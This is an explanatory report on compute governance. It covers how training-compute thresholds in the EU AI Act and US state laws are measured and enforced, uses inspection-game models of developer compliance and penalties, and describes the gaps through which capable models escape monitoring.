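# Game-theoretic models of compute governance and the detection gaps in FLOP-threshold monitoring

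## How training-compute thresholds work and who monitors them

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing work used to build it. Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. The European Union and three American states have written such thresholds into law, and the US federal government had one until January 2025.

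A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a training run exceeds it. This is hard because the duties it triggers cost money and developers can change their behaviour to avoid them. Cloud companies that rent out chips and states competing with one another also have their own interests. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out who would comply and how much checking it would take.

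### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total, but people often confuse it with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 A100s, even if none ever sat idle.

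For language models there is a shortcut that needs only the design of the model:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the factor of six. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of about 6N operations per token.

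Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In some designs, each token passes through only part of the model, so only the parameters active for that token count. A trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token would also take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

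The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, typically 20% to 60%. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a common number format. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 of them would need about three months to perform the 6 × 10^24 operations in the example. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ at most by a factor of two when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size is acceptable for research but more of a problem near a legal threshold, since doubling the example's count would put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

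Regulators and researchers also disagree about which operations to count toward the total. A recital of the EU AI Act includes pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote. That share has since grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They propose counting the computation that directly updates the released model's parameters and leaving out abandoned experiments and most synthetic data.

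### Why regulators chose this measure

Regulators want to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone uses them, which rules out most direct measures of danger. Capability tests require a finished model, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on them. But developers can estimate training compute as soon as they have a training plan. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross the threshold.

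Outsiders can also check the figure, at least roughly, because a hardware supplier may know how many chips ran and for how long. These details reveal little about the model's design or data.

The main argument for using compute as a threshold is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Compute is much more loosely linked to any particular skill. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance jumped only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Another advantage of compute thresholds is that large training runs are expensive. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a university laboratory is unlikely to reach that level by accident.

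Critics find the measure crude. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often beat larger ones and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 FLOP threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues, who answer Hooker point by point, largely concede that the numbers need better justification. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes an estimate that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve as a first filter, and that evaluations of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism, but it makes the filter's misses more serious, because a model the threshold misses never reaches those evaluations.

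### The thresholds and their penalties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies above it had to notify the government of current or planned training, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute.

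The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

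The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) returned to a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations, including those in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

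New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's law close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and revenue tier but a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out one new requirement, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois penalties and dates below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the EU AI Act.

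| Law | Threshold | Reporting and checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Incident reports within 72 hours; ownership disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
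| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

The American penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer in California's upper tier. The California and New York penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with less revenue that crosses 10^26 operations has legal duties but faces no fine under those clauses.

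It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still called it unclear whether the three frontier laws would face such a challenge. All three were still law in late October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed them. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

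### Training runs and computing clusters

All these laws set a threshold for training runs. Executive Order 14110 also set one for hardware, requiring companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. This duty applied to owning the cluster, regardless of how it was used. Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster can run finished models for customers as well as train new ones.

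A cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would have missed some hardware capable of a reportable training run of 10^26 FLOP, while catching large sites that train nothing. A cluster at that threshold would hold about 100,000 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, would complete such a run in about a month. A cluster a fifth of that size would take just under five months, which is longer than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual, but still practical. Lowering the threshold would catch more hardware but create more sites to monitor. One proposed treaty would go as low as 16 chips.

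Cluster thresholds have one practical advantage because data centers stay in place for years, whereas a training run leaves little outward trace after it ends.

### Who could observe a run, and who has to report it

The developer knows everything that goes into the compute count: the model's design, the data, the number of chips and their logs. Others have only some of this information. A cloud provider has billing and performance records for the chips it rents out. A chip seller knows who bought a large batch, though not what the buyer does with it, and an electricity supplier can tell that a site uses a lot of power. Regulators could combine these records with satellite images and company announcements to map large clusters. They could also estimate compute from a released model's test scores and question any developer whose model performs suspiciously well for its declared compute. Erben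 and colleagues discuss nearly all of these options, along with protection for employees who report violations.

Very little of this is compulsory. The revoked executive order also directed US cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers training highly capable models, a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. The EU and state laws in the table require developers to do the reporting. Erben and colleagues consider the EU's legal authority to obtain cloud providers' data unclear, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe anyway. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider and ask for both a hardware-based and a design-based estimate to see whether they match. But the model's provider supplies the inputs to both, so the comparison might catch a careless under-report but would not catch figures that were falsified consistently.

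California relies on self-reporting even more heavily. The California Legislature requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with seven items, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Readers therefore cannot use the report to check a developer's claim to be over the compute threshold, and a developer that claims to be under it publishes nothing. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them, which suggests the legislature was aware of the problem. New York's required disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the New York State Senate left the supervising office free to ask for more.

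Illinois's audits will add a second reviewer from 2028. They may do little to enforce the threshold, since a developer that has never acknowledged crossing 10^26 operations would presumably not hire an auditor. Protected whistleblowers may be more likely to expose such a developer. California bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks who report violations to the Attorney General.

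### The detection gap

A detection gap is training of concern that a monitor would not flag, either because the compute count stays below the threshold or because the monitor does not see the run.

Many training runs fall below the thresholds without any evasion. The example run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is under every threshold in the table, so its developer does not have to notify anyone. If algorithms keep improving at the pace mentioned earlier, then in nine months the same compute would train a model as capable as one that takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today, and that model would still be under the EU's threshold. Other runs only appear to fall below a threshold. A developer may report less compute than it used, or split a run across several cloud companies so that each records too little to report. Dividing or altering jobs so that none triggers a reporting duty is called compute structuring.

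Monitors miss some training runs because they have no access to data on them. The developer may own its chips and not report the run, or may train in a country whose authorities do not share information. The run may then use far more compute than the threshold, but monitors have no compute figure to check.

Erben and colleagues divide the enforcement problem into under-reported training runs and undeclared ones. Both are violations, so a higher chance of discovery or a larger fine could deter them. Neither would affect a capable model trained below the compute threshold, because its developer has broken no rule.

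## The inspection game: when a monitored developer complies

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break a rule. In compute governance, that party is a developer that may hide a reportable training run. Whether hiding the run is worthwhile depends on what the developer gains by hiding it, what it loses if an inspector finds it, and how often inspectors look. The model gives the detection probability above which the developer does better by complying.

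The model comes from Cold War arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating. Dresher (1962), also at RAND, modeled the problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* as a game in which an inspector could examine only a fixed number of items, such as products coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew from this work and now has applications well beyond arms control.

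Unlike ordinary quality control, these models give the inspector an opponent, who can choose to violate when and where inspectors are least likely to look. Faults in a factory do not depend on the inspection schedule. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, add that the inspector's main aim is to prevent violations, and catching them is a means to that end.

### Payoffs for the developer and the regulator

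Suppose a developer is planning a training run above a compute threshold. It can comply, by reporting the run and meeting the duties that follow, or violate, by hiding it. A regulator decides whether to inspect without knowing what the developer chose. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- g is the developer's gain from an undetected violation, such as the cost of the duties it avoids.
- b is the penalty for a detected violation. The developer then loses the gain as well.
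- d is the detection probability per inspection, meaning the chance that one inspection finds a violation that is there.
- c is the regulator's cost for one inspection.
- L is the regulator's loss from an undetected violation.

Both sides score zero if the developer complies and the regulator does not inspect. The table below uses g = 100, b = 300, c = 2, L = 100 and d = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

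| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator inspects | Regulator: −c = −2. Developer: 0 | Regulator: −c − (1 − d)L = −52. Developer: (1 − d)g − db = −100 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator: 0. Developer: 0 | Regulator: −L = −100. Developer: g = 100 |

No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable. If the regulator never inspects, the developer does best to violate. If the developer always violates, the regulator does best to inspect, which cuts its loss from 100 to 52. If the regulator always inspects, the developer does best to comply, but then the regulator loses 2 on each inspection and finds no violation, so it does better to stop. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) draws these incentives as arrows around the payoff table, and the arrows form a circle.

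### The mixed equilibrium

The game does have a stable solution if both sides use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. In this equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities. Each side must be indifferent between its two options, because otherwise it would always choose the one it preferred.

Let p be the probability that the regulator inspects. The chance that it inspects and also finds a violation is pd, so a developer that violates can expect (1 − pd)g − pdb, which simplifies to g − pd(g + b). Complying gives it zero. The two are equal when

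pd = g / (g + b)

Now let q be the probability that the developer violates. A regulator that does not inspect expects to lose qL. One that does inspect pays c and still loses q(1 − d)L, because some inspections miss. These are equal when

q = c / (dL)

With the numbers in the table, pd must be 100/400, or 25%. An inspection detects a violation only half the time when there is one, so the regulator must inspect half of all runs to reach 25%. The violation rate is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. Out of 100 such developers, the regulator would inspect 50, four would violate, and on average it would catch one of the four.

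Suppose inspections are less reliable, with d at only 0.2. Even if the regulator inspects every run, it has a 20% chance of catching a violation, which is below the 25% needed to deter one. A developer that violates still gains 20 on average (100 − 0.2 × 400), so it always violates. The regulator always inspects, because that is slightly better than not inspecting, and loses 82 on average per run.

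Inspecting the same run twice might help if the two inspections are independent. The chance that at least one finds the violation is then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is enough to deter the developer. But a second inspector who reads the same falsified logs as the first will probably miss the violation for the same reason.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let P be the overall probability that the regulator detects a violation, taking into account both how often it inspects and how often inspections succeed. The deterrence condition is

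P > g / (g + b)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a state under an arms control treaty. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for checking the work of companies that fine-tune models for customers, expresses the condition as a ratio. The penalty divided by the gain must exceed (1 − P)/P, where P is the probability of detection. If an auditor replays 10 of 200 records and only one is false, P is 5% and the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. If ten are false, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. Deterring small violations therefore requires much larger penalties relative to the gain, at least when the auditor picks records at random.

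The fines in the American state laws are so small that this condition is very hard to meet. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a developer gains $50 million by hiding a run.

| Penalty if detected | Detection probability needed to deter |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million | 98% |
| $3 million | 94% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $300 million | 14% |

The top row corresponds to California's cap of $1 million per violation. The bottom row corresponds to the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, applied to a company with a turnover of $10 billion. No inspection method is likely to reach a 98% detection probability against a developer that is trying to hide, but 14% seems achievable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that deterrence between two rival states does not require near-certain detection.

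The fine is only part of b. A developer may also lose customers, investors or the use of the model, and these losses could be much larger than $1 million. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) includes a similar loss in its game about whether companies properly remove data from trained models. In that game, an operator that fails an audit pays a fine and must also make corrections that leave the model less useful.

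On the other hand, the condition assumes that a detected violator loses its whole gain. A developer may keep some of it, for instance because its staff have learned how to train a better model. If it keeps the whole gain and only pays the fine, the condition becomes P > g/b, and a $1 million fine cannot deter a developer that would gain $50 million, even if detection is certain. Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport has this form. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare whether or not an inspector comes, so passengers are indifferent between buying a ticket and riding without one when the inspection probability equals the fare divided by the fine.

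### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

The violation rate, q = c/(dL), does not depend on the penalty b. If b doubles from 300 to 600 in the original example, the required overall detection probability falls from 25% to about 14%. The regulator then inspects 29% of runs instead of 50%, but the violation rate stays at 4%.

This happens because the regulator responds to the penalty too. A larger penalty makes violations less attractive, so inspections find fewer of them and are no longer worth their cost. The regulator then cuts back inspections until some developers gain from violating again. Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. It contradicts the economist Gary Becker's well-known 1968 argument that a maximum penalty combined with minimal detection effort deters best. Spengler explains that, in Tsebelis's account,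 Becker's result holds only if enforcement does not respond to what criminals do.

Tsebelis's remedy is to change the payoffs of the police. For compute monitoring, this could mean cheaper or more reliable inspections, or an agency that has more to lose when it misses a violation. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1 would halve the violation rate from 4% to 2%. Costs could be a constraint, since *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that one proposed treaty would require inspections of around 30,000 sites a year in many scenarios. The agency's stake matters just as much. The public bears most of the harm from a dangerous model, and if the agency's payoffs reflect only half of that harm, the violation rate doubles from 4% to 8%.

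Tsebelis's result is still a poor argument against raising very small fines, because it applies only where the penalty is already large enough for inspections to deter. In the case where d was 0.2 and every developer violated, raising the penalty from 300 to just above 400 makes a mixed equilibrium possible, and the violation rate drops from 100% to 10%. Further increases don't change that rate. If a violation gains the developer $50 million and inspections succeed half the time, any penalty below $50 million leaves violation profitable even under constant inspection. A $1 million fine is far below that threshold, so a large increase could greatly reduce violations.

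Researchers also disagree about whether the result holds for real offenders. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion in a version of the game where police and public are each uncertain about the other. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into smaller parts, rebuilt them from empirical studies of criminal justice, and found that severity may affect offending after all.

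### Committing to inspections in advance

The 4% violation rate also depends on the regulator deciding each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy beforehand. The inspected party cannot make a similar threat, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly say that it will violate the rule.

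Suppose the regulator in the example commits to inspecting 51% of runs. A violation is now worth 100 − 0.51 × 0.5 × 400 = −2 to the developer, so the developer complies. The regulator's expected cost falls from 4 per developer to about 1, although it inspects only slightly more often than before. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves more generally that a player who can commit does at least as well in equilibrium as one who cannot.

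Higher penalties also become useful again when the regulator can commit to an inspection rate. With b at 600, the regulator could announce a rate of 29% and still get full compliance, so the larger penalty reduces inspection costs.

A promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so an agency with a tight budget will be tempted to skip some. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, suggest that one body could plan the inspections and another carry them out, or that the regulator could keep public records that let outsiders check its sampling. A statute can also take the decision away from the agency, as Illinois's does by requiring yearly audits of developers that acknowledge being covered.

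### Limited inspections and repeated play

A regulator can run out of inspections even if it keeps its promises. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of Dresher's game, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over several periods while the other side counts them.

The simplest case has one inspection and two months, with the same gain of 100 and penalty of 300. An inspection always finds a violation committed that month. If the regulator inspects in the first month, the developer can safely violate in the second. The regulator therefore inspects in the first month only one time in five and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. A developer that violates at once can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. One that waits to see whether the regulator inspects also expects 20, because one time in five it can take the 100 without risk.

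Commitment does not solve this problem. Von Stengel proves that the other side complies with a committed inspector as long as any inspections remain, then violates freely.

Hiding the inspection would help much more. If the developer could not tell whether the regulator had already inspected, the regulator could pick one of the two months at random. A violation in either month would then have a 50% chance of being detected, twice what the deterrence condition requires. Developers will notice an inspector who visits a data center, but a regulator can examine cloud billing records or electricity data without their knowing, which is a reason to prefer remote checks where they work.

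A regulator and a large developer will probably deal with each other for years, and this long relationship can partly replace commitment. Achim and Knoepfle model a regulator that cannot commit but faces the same firm indefinitely. In the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, it inspects on a schedule the firm can predict. If the regulator skips a scheduled inspection, the firm concludes that monitoring has stopped and no longer complies. To avoid this, the regulator carries out each inspection even though it already knows it will find nothing. The firm also reports its own lapses and pays less if it does so early.

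Random inspections would be cheaper if the regulator could commit to them. Without commitment they do not help, because when no inspection happens, a firm cannot easily tell whether the regulator skipped one or none was due.

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, predictable inspections work only because compliance persists, so an inspection today reveals something about how the firm behaved earlier. As that persistence shrinks, the cost of enforcement grows without limit. This is a serious problem for compute monitoring, because a developer that knows the schedule could train between inspections and leave little trace. Requiring developers or cloud providers to keep tamper-resistant logs would make past runs visible to later inspectors.

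### Unknown payoffs and imperfect violators

All of these calculations assume that the regulator knows what a violation is worth to the developer, but the developer knows this much better than the regulator does. An overall detection probability of 25% with a penalty of 300 deters any developer whose gain is below 100, but deterring one that stands to gain 200 would require a detection probability of 40%. A regulator that bases its inspections on the average developer will therefore fail to deter the developers with the most to gain, who may well be the ones training the most capable models. Higher penalties can compensate only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

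False alarms, in which the regulator flags a permitted activity as a violation, weaken deterrence too. Suppose one in five inspections of a compliant developer raises a false alarm, which costs the developer 100 in delays and legal fees. Complying is now less attractive, so the regulator has to inspect 56% of runs instead of 50%. Avenhaus points out that inspectors can often choose how sensitive their test is. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best by publicly committing to the lowest false alarm rate at which violating is no longer worthwhile.

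Companies may comply more or less often than the assumption of a rational violator predicts. Many would obey the law even if nobody checked, while others may break it by accident, for example by misjudging their compute near the threshold. *ReplayAudit* also assumes that the violator cares only about its average payoff. A cautious company would be easier to deter than the condition implies, and one that expects to fail without a better model might break the law even if doing so lowers its average payoff.

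Players also might not settle into the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar game to two AI models in training, one of which solves programming problems while the other audits its answers. They find that players who learn gradually generally do not return to the mixed equilibrium after leaving it, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards instead. Regulators and developers also learn gradually, so their behaviour might cycle between lax and strict periods.

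Munich's ticket inspections are a rare case where the model can be checked against real data. According to Avenhaus, the city's figures roughly fit the predicted inspection rate, which is the fare divided by the fine. The model also predicts that income from fines will just cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that it covered only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that people who regularly travel without a ticket learn to recognise the inspectors before they are checked. A developer that sets out to hide a training run would presumably study its inspectors at least as carefully, so a detection rate measured on ordinary computing jobs probably overstates the chance of catching it.

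## The EU threshold: capable models that fall below it lawfully

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can train a highly capable model, count its compute honestly and still have none of the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The size of this detection gap depends on which computation the EU counts and how much capability developers can gain without adding much to the count.

### The presumption of systemic risk

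Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). The presumption substitutes for direct evidence of those capabilities, which is hard to get before training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the article. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, should estimate the model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission of the figure to two significant digits. If it is below, the provider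 has to keep tracking the total while it develops the model, since later training may push it over.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is an exception and does not match the most advanced models, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and a provider whose challenge succeeds must notify again if the facts change substantially.

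### Designation below the threshold

To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act, lists some of the criteria: the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can therefore consider much that a compute count does not measure.

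The provider of a model above the threshold must show that it is less capable than presumed, but if a model is below the threshold, the Commission must first notice it and then show that it belongs with the most advanced models.

The timing also favours developers below the threshold. A designated model's provider takes on the duties only when the Commission informs it of the designation, whereas a provider that crossed 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission has them from the moment of crossing and may be fined. Designation ends the savings from avoiding the duties but does not recover past savings. In the inspection game, the penalty b is zero for a developer that stays below the threshold lawfully. The deterrence condition P > g/(g + b) then requires a detection probability above 100%, so the prospect of designation alone cannot make staying under the threshold unprofitable.

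The European Commission may also have little information about these models. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, but the Commission exempts open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. It can at least download and test open models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

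Read literally, Article 51 already covers a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because training compute is only one way to establish that they do. But the Commission had not yet specified the capability tests when it issued its guidelines. Until it does, a provider must notify the Commission only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

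### What counts toward 10^25

The European Commission generally expects providers to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions, some of them large.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
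| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

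The Commission's rule on merged models counts all the components. It is stricter than the rule Erben and colleagues had suggested for some combined models, which counted only the largest component. They acknowledged that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable even if the true total is 1.2 × 10^25.

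The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can neither learn nor estimate that model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

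This leaves a gap for original models trained with compute just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the fine-tuning took 22% as much compute as the original training, so under the one-third rule neither company has to notify the Commission. If the first company had done the same fine-tuning, it would have crossed the threshold. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

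### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, such as by improving a model's design or removing duplicates and low-quality text from its training data. The count doesn't reflect these gains because it measures only the number of operations.

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. This assumed rate is somewhat faster than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier, which is about 2.5 times a year. The table compares the two rates.

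| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency triples yearly | Compute needed if it doubles every nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

Either rate puts the capability well below the threshold within a year, so the choice between them makes little difference here. If efficiency triples each year, the compute required would fall to 10^23 FLOP in a little over four years. The Commission does not normally consider a model below that level general-purpose. Nobody knows the true rate precisely. Erben and colleagues describe the experiments needed to measure it as prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund some themselves.

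The EU's threshold is static, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, while the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a frontier run that starts at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP grows to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. The threshold is then one-sixteenth of the compute used in a frontier run. If training efficiency also triples each year, the threshold is nine times the compute needed to match the original 10^25 run.

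Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, 10^25 FLOP soon covers too many. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed it at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models, and reviewing it twice a year. They also suggest linking it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the threshold is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve.

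The Act leans toward covering the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise over time. On this reading, older capabilities can drop out without the threshold having failed. But a model that could help someone build a weapon can remain dangerous after better models appear. It may become less dangerous as society develops defences, which is one reason Erben and colleagues give for raising thresholds, but defences may not improve as fast as training costs fall. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the July 2026 text still sets it at 10^25 FLOP.

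### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers can fine-tune a model and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The EU counts the compute used for both toward its threshold when the provider does them, but both can add a lot of capability with little compute.

The evidence changed quickly around 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos found that conventional fine-tuning with 14.4% of a language model's original training compute improved its performance by only about 2%. Then developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described the results in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o1, which probably started from GPT-4o, scored 77% on graduate-level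 science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, compared with 50%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 compute for longer on each question.

A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have 10% more training of this kind and stay below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a 5-fold gain, this model would perform like one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

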